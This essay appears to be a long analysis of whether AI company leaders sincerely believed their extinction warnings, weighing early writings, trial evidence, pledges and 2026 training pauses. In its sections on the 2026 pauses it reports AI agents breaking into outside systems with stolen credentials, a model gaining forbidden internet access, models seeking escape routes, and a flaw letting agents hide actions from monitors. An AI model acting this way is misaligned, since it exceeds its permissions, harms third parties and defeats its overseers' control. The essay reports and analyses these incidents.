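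Altman's reply was private and fits the later warning, but it is very weak evidence of what he believed. He had called Musk his hero in the same conversation. The Daily Beast reported that nine days earlier he had asked Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who has children with Musk, whether he should tweet something nice about Musk. He was trying to make peace, so he was unlikely to reply that civilisation would be fine. It is also unclear which danger he was agreeing about, since in his own message he worried about Google or anyone else gaining sole control of AGI.

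### Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Musk

Shane Legg, who signed the extinction statement as a co-founder of DeepMind, has the best early record. In 2008, two years before he and Hassabis started the company with Mustafa Suleyman, he wrote at the end of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. By then he had a start-up whose interests might have influenced what he said, but he wrote the thesis before the company existed and could expect few people to read it.

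Musk has a clear record too. He made his "demon" remark before OpenAI was founded and long before he started his own company, xAI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) noted that he had donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year to spend. Musk could easily afford the donation, but he had no AI company that stood to benefit from it.

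There is little early record of Amodei's views. The first trace of his interest is in the acknowledgements to Altman's 2015 post, which thank several people, "especially Dario", for reading drafts. This shows that he took the subject seriously enough to comment at length, but not that he agreed. In 2016, while working at Google, he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. The paper said there was no need to invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss such accidents usefully. He seems unlikely to have written that if he was planning to build a career on warnings of extinction, but it doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was.

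According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*, Musk once called an OpenAI intern a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting. Amodei, who then led a safety team there, helped present the intern with a trophy shaped like a golden donkey's backside. The judge at the trial let the jury see a photograph of it. OpenAI's staff evidently argued about safety among themselves years before ChatGPT brought them a public they might want to impress, though the story leaves out exactly what they disagreed about.

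Hassabis is harder still to judge by the pre-motive test, because he has run an AI company since 2010. But he appears to have written a private e-mail to Musk on 2 January 2016, though the sender's name is blacked out in the version first released. The sender told Musk that making AI research open to everyone was no panacea for safety and might even increase the danger to the world. The sender also linked to Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post that compares OpenAI's plan to mailing every household instructions for building an atomic bomb.

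Hassabis had other reasons to object to openness, since OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers, many of whom like to publish. Still, he privately urged a rival to be cautious, with arguments that make sense only if advanced AI is dangerous.

Sutskever replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup". So OpenAI's founders privately discussed a public message that helped them hire people and that they expected to move away from, but that message was about openness. Sutskever treated the possibility of an unsafe AI improving itself very quickly as a real problem, in a note to people he had no need to frighten.

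### What came out in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning the organization into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", but witnesses still talked about those risks.

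Musk testified that he had had "extreme concerns" about AI for a long time. He said OpenAI existed because Larry Page, one of Google's founders, had called him a "speciesist" for preferring that AI not wipe out humanity. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) reported that when he kept returning to the end of the world, the judge cut him off, saying of the jury, "They got it. It's enough." His fear is well documented from 2014, but in court he had a new reason to stress it, because the more dangerous AI seemed, the nobler his donations and the worse the alleged betrayal would look. The judge also remarked, with the jury out of the room, that he was building the same technology himself.

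Altman's testimony was mostly about a different danger. Fortune quoted him as saying he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He described a "hair-raising" moment in 2017, when they asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died. Musk said he hadn't thought about it much and might pass control to his children, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Altman was under oath, but the story also helped his defence.

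An e-mail from the time supports him. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted would let him become the dictator. They admitted they had been afraid to raise this in case they lost him as a partner. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to stay. They had risked losing their biggest backer, although they also stood to gain power by refusing him.

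These messages show real concern about what AGI might do to the world. But the founders wrote more about who would control AGI than about whether anyone could control it. A dictator with a superintelligence might well cause a catastrophe comparable to extinction, so the concern partly matches the 2023 warnings. It doesn't match the fear Altman described in his blog post, that a machine would kill people because they are in its way.

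In the same e-mail, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. They had worked with him for almost two years and couldn't tell, so strangers with a few dozen of his messages should be cautious about inferring his motives.

Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's honesty. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that former board members described a pattern of behaviour relating to his candour, and that Murati said he did not always tell the truth. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so." If he misled his colleagues, his e-mails to them lose some of the extra weight that private remarks usually deserve, whichever view of AI they support.

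The lawyers' client claimed that Altman had misled him, so they would have wanted a message in which Altman admitted that his fear was an act, but no such message seems to have come out. That counts only slightly in Altman's favour, because the judge kept steering the case away from the dangers of AI and few people put such an admission in writing.

The trial ended without a finding on whether Altman had shared Musk's fears or merely used them. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and the court dismissed the case because Musk had filed it too late.

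### What an employee told Lovely

Around the end of 2023, Lovely asked an employee at a leading AI company whether the founders took existential risk seriously. He published the answer in The Obsolete Newsletter without naming the employee. The employee, who said they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", did not think hype or regulatory capture was much of a motive and said "usually it's quite a genuine concern."

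This is the only account that claims to cover the leaders in general, and it dates from the right year. But readers don't know who the employee is, which leaders the account covers, or whom "usually" leaves out. A court would call it hearsay, since Lovely is passing on one person's impression of what others said. The employee also worked for a company that looks better if its founders are honest. Even an employee with no stake in the company's image could have been wrong, because founders have reasons to sound worried in front of worried researchers.

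By 2026 staff were saying similar things under their own names. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned in September that AI could end humanity, the company's head of alignment wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Fortune reported that he put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 percent. Unlike Lovely's source, he can be held to that statement. But he was describing what people at one company believed three years later, not what Altman or Hassabis believed when they signed.

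### Was fear already useful in 2015?

A sceptic can accept that all these documents are genuine and still say they come too late to be evidence of sincerity. Talk of dangerous AI was already fashionable by 2015. Bostrom's book had become a *New York Times* best-seller in 2014, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Musk had shown he would pay to reduce the danger, and his name attracted researchers. Anyone who wanted to start an AI laboratory in 2015 therefore had good reason to sound afraid. In this respect, Altman's messages to Musk resemble the girl's seven statements in *Tome*, which she made after the alleged motive had arisen.

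That fairly describes the e-mails and the conference remark, and possibly Altman's public warnings after OpenAI's launch.

That explanation fits the February blog post much less well. When Altman raised the idea of a laboratory three months later, he asked if Musk had any thoughts on whether it would be good for Y Combinator to start one. Musk said it was "probably worth a conversation". Two men who had been planning a laboratory since the winter would not have written to each other like that. Altman might have had a vaguer motive in February, such as wanting the respect of Musk or of people who admired Bostrom. Several people who read his drafts worked on AI risk or took a close interest in it. This makes the post somewhat less convincing than a private diary would be, but a wish for respect is a much weaker reason to pretend than the prospect of a billion-dollar laboratory.

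The objection applies even less to Legg's thesis, which he wrote six years before Bostrom's book came out. It doesn't apply to Musk either, because the money being sought was his own.

Another problem with the claim about recruits is that, if OpenAI's founders thought fear was their best way to recruit, they didn't use it when they most needed it. In December 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent, and that the opening mattered most. The two openings they drafted mentioned benefiting humanity, spreading the technology widely and not having to make a profit, but not extinction. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his new researchers large counter-offers, he suggested raising their pay.

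Altman, Legg and Musk probably believed AI was extremely dangerous before they had much to gain from saying so. The early evidence suggests the same about Amodei and Hassabis, but only weakly.

### From 2015 to 2023

An early belief is only partial evidence of a later one, because people change their minds. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that Altman believed his warning in 2015. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that someone who believed it then still did in May 2023, and a 30 percent chance that someone who doubted it then had come to believe it. The probability that he believed it in 2023 is then (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3), or 75 percent. If a new e-mail made her certain that he believed it in 2015, the figure would rise only to 80 percent. To be more confident than that, she would need to know more about the years in between.

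Even if she were certain Altman still believed it, she would not know why he spoke when he did. His written testimony to the Senate, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, did not mention extinction. If he was afraid on both dates, something other than fear explains the difference. He may have been more willing to speak once hundreds of scientists were doing so, or he may have seen an advantage for OpenAI. In 2015 he had planned to hold back a letter he apparently agreed with until the moment suited him, and he could have done the same with a warning in 2023.

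## Did the companies act as though they believed the warnings?

The executives who signed the extinction statement kept building AI, and many people take this as proof that they didn't mean it. In a June 2026 blog post, *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagined Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. He thought Anthropic had just done much the same in a report on AI that might improve itself beyond human control.

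Newport thinks the only moral course for companies that truly believe their products could destroy the economy or the species is to stop at once and use everything they have to stop the other laboratories too. If they don't believe it, he argues, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, which he calls "equally monstrous".

This is an argument about what the companies should do. It bears on what the executives believe only if they would do the right thing once they recognized it, and people often don't. One of Newport's readers pointed to the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their business was dangerous and carried on. The comparison is imperfect, because extinction would also kill the AI executives and their children, but a person can still believe a warning and act badly.

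### Building because others will

Someone who believes the warnings might also think that building AI is the right thing to do. David Krueger, an AI researcher, described this view in testimony to Canada's parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca. He called the executives "desperate", because they were a few years away from building something that scared them and wanted someone to step in and defuse the race. One of their reasons for continuing, he said, was "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He said they also wanted to make a great deal of money, and that some people in the industry would like AI to replace humanity. Krueger thought the executives were wrong to assume that nobody could stop the race, because governments could do so by controlling the supply of computer chips.

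Altman had reasoned similarly in his 2015 e-mail to Musk. In 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, he wrote that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do grievous harm, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too".

A laboratory's founders could be terrified of AI and still think they ought to build it. Suppose they think catastrophe is 15 percent likely if a careless rival leads and 10 percent likely if they lead themselves. If staying out would give the rival the lead, building reduces the risk by five percentage points. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* attributed a similar calculation to Anthropic, with roughly an 80 percent chance of things going well if it moves fast and 60 percent if somebody else does.

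The result depends heavily on the probabilities assumed. The laboratory might have only a 40 percent chance of winning, and its entry might make the rival hurry, which could raise the danger to 19 percent if the rival wins. The overall danger is then (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 19), or 15.4 percent, slightly worse than if the laboratory had stayed out. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and founders are likely to think well of their own caution. Another commenter on the same post guessed that Amodei would put the danger below 1 percent if his own company reached superintelligence first.

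Amodei and Newport agree that a company should stop if the danger is great enough, but they disagree about how great it must be. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Most people would want a truck off the road if it had those odds of killing someone, and Newport may well be right that no company is entitled to take such a risk with other people's lives, but that wouldn't show that Amodei made the figure up.

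The race argument serves someone who only wants to build AI just as well as someone who believes the warnings. In its June report, Anthropic said that slowing AI down would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors" catch up. The technology writer Karl Bode called this passage "zero calorie fantasy fluff" in *Selling You The End Of The World*. He thought the company had no intention of pausing and was getting free marketing from headlines that claimed it had asked for a pause.

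Continued building is therefore poor evidence of whether a company's leaders believed the warnings. Researchers who believed them and thought they should stop mostly don't run AI companies; Hinton, for example, left Google. Nearly all of those who remain in charge have accepted some version of the race argument. Suppose nine in ten sincere laboratory heads would keep building, and so would all of those who gave the warnings only for strategic reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, and a reader who thought a particular executive 75 percent likely to be sincere should lower that to 73 percent.

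Other conduct could be better evidence of what an executive believes. If he is racing only because he fears a careless rival, he should be willing to give up some of his lead when he has one, and should keep his safety promises when they become expensive. He should also want a binding agreement to end the race, though the companies' lobbying record on this is mixed at best. An executive who just wants to build AI has little reason to do any of these things unless they benefit him in some other way.

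### Promises and delays up to 2025

An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none paused. Some signatories even started building language models themselves. Musk signed the letter in the month he incorporated xAI, which released its chatbot, Grok, that November. Emad Mostaque also signed, and his company, Stability AI, released language models in April.

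Neither man clearly broke the letter's terms. Stability AI's models were far smaller than GPT-4, and the first Grok scored below GPT-4 on xAI's own tests. But Musk was plainly preparing to compete. Judging by his record before OpenAI, he was as sincerely afraid of AI as any of these leaders, yet he still built it. His case counts against assuming that leaders who build AI don't believe their own warnings.

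Two delays from before the warnings are more useful evidence. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as months of work to make it safer. But in the meantime it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, so it was hardly holding back from the market. According to a profile in TIME, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until the following March because it was afraid of speeding up the race. That delay may have been very expensive, because ChatGPT became famous in between. But the explanation comes from Anthropic itself, and a young company might also have wanted time to improve its product.

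OpenAI made its most testable promise in July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement. It said it would give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that share. Both leaders left that month, OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

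OpenAI's failure to keep the promise counts against Altman's sincerity. The promise meant something because keeping it would have required a large sacrifice from the company. Someone who believed the warnings might also have broken it for lack of chips, but he would have had a stronger reason than anyone else to find them. The failure counts much less against Sutskever, who had signed the same extinction statement and gave up his position at OpenAI, though he soon founded another company to build superintelligence.

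Google DeepMind's record is less clear. In May 2024 Google joined other companies in promising to be open about how they assess the risks of their most powerful models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise, and Google said it was meeting its commitments. The delay is weak evidence of whether Hassabis feared extinction, since companies publish things late for many mundane reasons.

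Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In May 2025 it applied a stricter level of protection to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It kept its promise, but it was able to release the model the same day, so its willingness to pause had still not been tested.

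### The pledge and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic gave up that promise the following February. The other main actions of 2026 were delays, and the companies have not published what any delay cost them.

| When in 2026 | What the company did | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards fall behind | Some trust, but no revenue |
| February to June | Anthropic keeps its model Mythos from general release | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
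| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run until the 28th | At least two weeks of that training |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Sales of one version |
| November to January | Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks |

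Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy adopts the race argument, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped believing in the danger. But Anthropic could have used the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge. The pledge barely constrained the company then, because its models were too weak to trigger a pause, and the company withdrew it as the constraint was becoming real. Anthropic may honestly have hoped that rivals or governments would follow its example and then seen that they hadn't. Either way, the original pledge is much weaker evidence that Anthropic believed its warnings than it seemed at the time.

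Amodei answered Calvin with a list that included the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reported Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. If so, Anthropic gave up more than in any later pause, and it did this before the summer's incidents. Anthropic said at the time that the model was too dangerous for the public, which critics called advertising. It could also have expected lawsuits if it released a powerful hacking tool. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

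Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon cost it business as well. In February, Nolan recounts, the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose customers over a principle, but someone who dismissed the risk of extinction could have refused for the same reasons.

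#### OpenAI's pauses

The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The September pause began after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

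Any company would want to stop its software from breaking into other companies, because it could face lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, whatever its chief executive thought about extinction. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. OpenAI's pauses are about equally likely whether its leaders feared human extinction or large legal costs.

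How OpenAI used the time is a little more informative. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments and set its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found several, which OpenAI says it fixed. This was serious work on controlling AI systems, and somebody worried about superintelligence would want it done, but so would a head of security who had just dealt with two escapes.

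On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system from earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that they had not verified the fixes.

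OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company gave up a model it was ready to sell. Its internal tests had shown that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits people set for it, but few outsiders would have known if OpenAI had quietly released it. However, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and selling one two months after the Hugging Face attack would have been reckless for commercial reasons alone. The loss may also have been brief. Mowshowitz was already waiting for version 6.2 when he reviewed Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

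#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay looks more like a free choice. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security, after already moving dozens. The 100 are roughly 2 percent of its staff of about 5,300, though they include several senior leaders.

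Anthropic had had several incidents, though perhaps no single one caused the delay. In July it revealed that its models had hacked three organisations. In its prospectus, published on 26 October, it disclosed that four models had reached outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). One of them got administrator access to somebody else's system and saw a person's private data. Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving the internet connected.

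The prospectus also mentioned the delay, a month before Amodei's essay, and said it was to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. A stolen model could do terrible harm, but the weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no fear of extinction would guard them too. Amodei's essay gave a second reason, improving the model's alignment, which fits the warnings better.

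In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer who distrusts the warnings asked how outsiders could know that Anthropic had paused, since none of them had seen the original date. He still believed the company had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he noted that it kept releasing products. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

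Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI may develop, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, which also means the company probably loses much less than six weeks of progress.

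Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland thinks this would do more than the delay if the company kept it up, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. But Amodei wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait fits a company that believes the warnings but fears falling behind, and it fits equally well a company that wants credit for restraint without giving up much. The developer at Tech Trenches complained that Anthropic had not said who would check that it waited the 14 days.

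Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced the delay, although they had fallen below their initial price the week before, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement. But if investors liked the delay, an executive who cared only about strategy would also have been glad to announce it, so the announcement would be weak evidence that Anthropic believed its warnings.

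Amodei would have had political reasons too. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, which had written the extinction statement, had just declared that the company was not safe. Amodei was also asking Congress for new laws, and a company looks more convincing when it has already done some of what it wants the law to require. On the same day, OpenAI published a statement, signed by Altman and Brockman, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The statement named no threshold or date, so OpenAI gave up even less by making it than Anthropic did by its delay.

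Belief in the warnings still explains some of this behavior better than the alternatives do. A company worried only about lawsuits and protesters had little need to move 100 of its model builders, and could have fixed its security without delaying anything. Publicity alone is also a weak explanation for the length of the Mythos delay, because a much shorter delay would have drawn the same coverage.

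### From 2026 back to 2023

Even an undeniably sincere pause in 2026 would reveal little about what anyone believed in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down, neither of which existed in 2023. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a swarm of disobedient agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

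An executive who had only pretended to be afraid in 2023 could have been frightened by the events of 2026. If those events would lead a leader who had been sincere to pause 90 percent of the time, and one who had been pretending to pause 75 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. A reader who was 75 percent confident that the leader was sincere in 2023 would become 78 percent confident after seeing a pause.

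The lack of a pause in 2023 is also only weak evidence of insincerity, if Amodei's explanation is right. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their dangers to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Somebody who feared later models could have held this specific reason, but it would be more convincing if he had given it in 2023, before he needed to explain why he had changed his mind. A pause could also have given time for other things, such as negotiating the yearly limits on progress that OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023.

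## Do the tests count against the warnings as much as against the reassurance?

Altman gave some of the best-known warnings of 2023 and most of the later reassurance. He may have believed both, neither or only one of them, which leaves four hypotheses:

1. Both were sincere. Altman feared extinction in 2023 and honestly became calmer, or he thought all along that it was possible but unlikely.
2. Both were strategic. He said whatever helped OpenAI at the time.
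3. The warnings were sincere and the reassurance was strategic. He was still afraid but stopped admitting it.
4. The warnings were strategic and the reassurance was sincere. He was never very worried, and his calm statements are the honest ones.

A statement he believed counts as sincere even if he also chose a moment that suited OpenAI.

### Who holds each view

Altman comes closest to claiming he was sincere both times, though he was talking about jobs, not extinction. In May 2026 he told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's effect on the economy. Moneywise quoted him as saying that people thought he could have spared the world a lot of fear-mongering, but that he had seen a real risk at the time and thought he should talk about it.

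A commenter under Lovely's essay suggested that Altman's warnings and reassurances were both strategic, but doubted that this was true of most AI leaders. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, is suspicious of the whole industry and calls its frightening predictions self-promotion disguised as self-criticism. He thinks no better of Altman's promise of "universal extreme wealth", which he translates as "lend me money".

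Lovely leans towards thinking that the warnings were sincere and the reassurance strategic. He guesses that Altman meant what he wrote in 2015 and dropped the subject when it became convenient to do so. Casey Newton took a similar view in Platformer in April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the chief executives had been honest when they warned of new risks. He wrote that a call for calm "does ring hollow" from someone who had spent a decade sounding the alarm.

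David Sacks comes closest to the view that the warnings were strategic and the later reassurances are right. In August 2025, while advising the White House on AI, he said "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and called the situation "Goldilocks", according to Fortune (2025). Two months later he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). But Sacks had his own reasons for being calm and did not vouch for Altman's sincerity.

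Several critics in 2026 fit none of these views, because they called the warnings a sales pitch without calling them insincere. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio argued that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that he didn't doubt the good faith of the Anthropic researchers who had just warned of extinction. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but after talking to people connected to the companies, he has come to believe that their commitment to futurist ideas is real.

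These critics no longer claim that the speakers were lying. Tests of sincerity can't refute the view that warnings help sales whether or not anyone intends it, because that view is compatible with all four hypotheses. A speaker can also believe a warning and still exaggerate it. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, Krueger called it "demonstrably false" that the idea of extinction was a corporate stunt, but allowed that the executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

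### The seven tests in both directions

This table shows how Altman does on each test. "For" and "against" refer to his sincerity, not to whether he was right.

| Test | 2023 warnings | Later reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Slightly against: they came close to deals, as most of his statements do | Slightly against: he changed his tone in six months, with little new evidence |
| Cost | Slightly for: they invited regulation of OpenAI | Slightly against: he staked nothing and pleased investors |
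| Private words | Slightly for: his messages agree, but he was courting Musk | No clear result: no known private remark contradicts it |
| Conduct | Moderately against: OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for safety | No clear result: an optimist would also have opposed strict laws |
| Earlier statements | Fairly strongly for: he wrote his February 2015 post before OpenAI existed | Slightly against: he used to say the opposite |
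| Peers | Slightly for: most people who sell AI did not warn of extinction | Slightly against: most of them sounded calm too |
| Reasons | Slightly for: he gave detailed reasons in 2015 and brief ones in 2023 | Slightly for: he said AI had arrived with less upheaval than expected |

The warnings do better than the reassurance on four tests and worse on conduct, and the other two are close. Only the 2015 post makes a large difference. The two entries for peers also rest on the same fact, that most technology executives sounded calm, which counts for the warnings and against the reassurance.

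That fact is less reliable than it was, because people who run giant technology companies evidently don't always sound calm. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Nadella, who had not been worried in 2023, backed "deliberate pacing", while Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, as The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reported.

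Altman's tone has also changed too quickly for slow changes in OpenAI's finances to explain it. Six weeks after he published *The Gentle Singularity*, he told Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*). In September 2026 he was optimistic about start-ups in one interview, days after describing AI as sobering in another. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* denied that this was hypocrisy and described it as a company managing two audiences at once. If that is right, neither the alarming interview nor the cheerful one is much of a guide to what Altman believes.

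In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in an internal memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that "our positive message will win over time", according to Platformer. Dresser was rallying her colleagues against a rival whose reported revenue had overtaken OpenAI's, so she had reason to say this whatever the sales figures showed. The memo is still some evidence that optimism was good for business in 2026, but it doesn't show which message was good for business in 2023, or whether Altman believed the positive one.

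OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability if people used its models to cause serious harm, as long as it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. This support barely counts against the reassurance. An executive who was sure that no such harm would happen would have little use for the protection, but his lawyers would probably want it anyway.

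### Scores for Altman and Amodei

Amodei's case needs its own numbers, partly because his record goes back further than Altman's blog post. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, in Astral Codex Ten, cites a 62-page strategy debate from October 2013 between Amodei, Yudkowsky and other people interested in AI safety. Amodei was not working in the technology industry at the time. The debate shows that he was thinking about the danger more than a year before he commented on Altman's draft, though he could have taken part as a sceptic.

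In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped the organisations building AI would cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who told OpenAI's executives that they might avert a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. Amodei's support for this work is better evidence of sincerity than a worried message to a possible investor, because a senior colleague saw no commercial benefit in it.

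The ratios below are invented, since nobody has measured them. Ratios above 1 favour sincerity, and those below 1 count against it. Where a cell has two ratios, the second allows for overlap with other tests. Every column starts at even odds, or 50 percent, so the results depend only on the tests. "Amodei's optimism" refers to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

| Test | Altman's warnings | Altman's reassurance | Amodei's warnings | Amodei's optimism |
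|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost | 1.25 | 0.8 → 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 → 1 |
| Private words | 1.2 → 1 | 1 | 1.5 → 1.2 | 1 |
| Conduct | 0.7 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Earlier statements | 2.5 | 0.8 → 1 | 2 | 0.9 → 1 |
| Peers | 1.25 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 |
| Reasons | 1.2 → 1 | 1.25 | 1.2 → 1 | 1.5 |
| Chance of sincerity, no merging | 76% | 31% | 85% | 41% |
| Chance of sincerity, overlaps merged | 64% | 47% | 75% | 55% |

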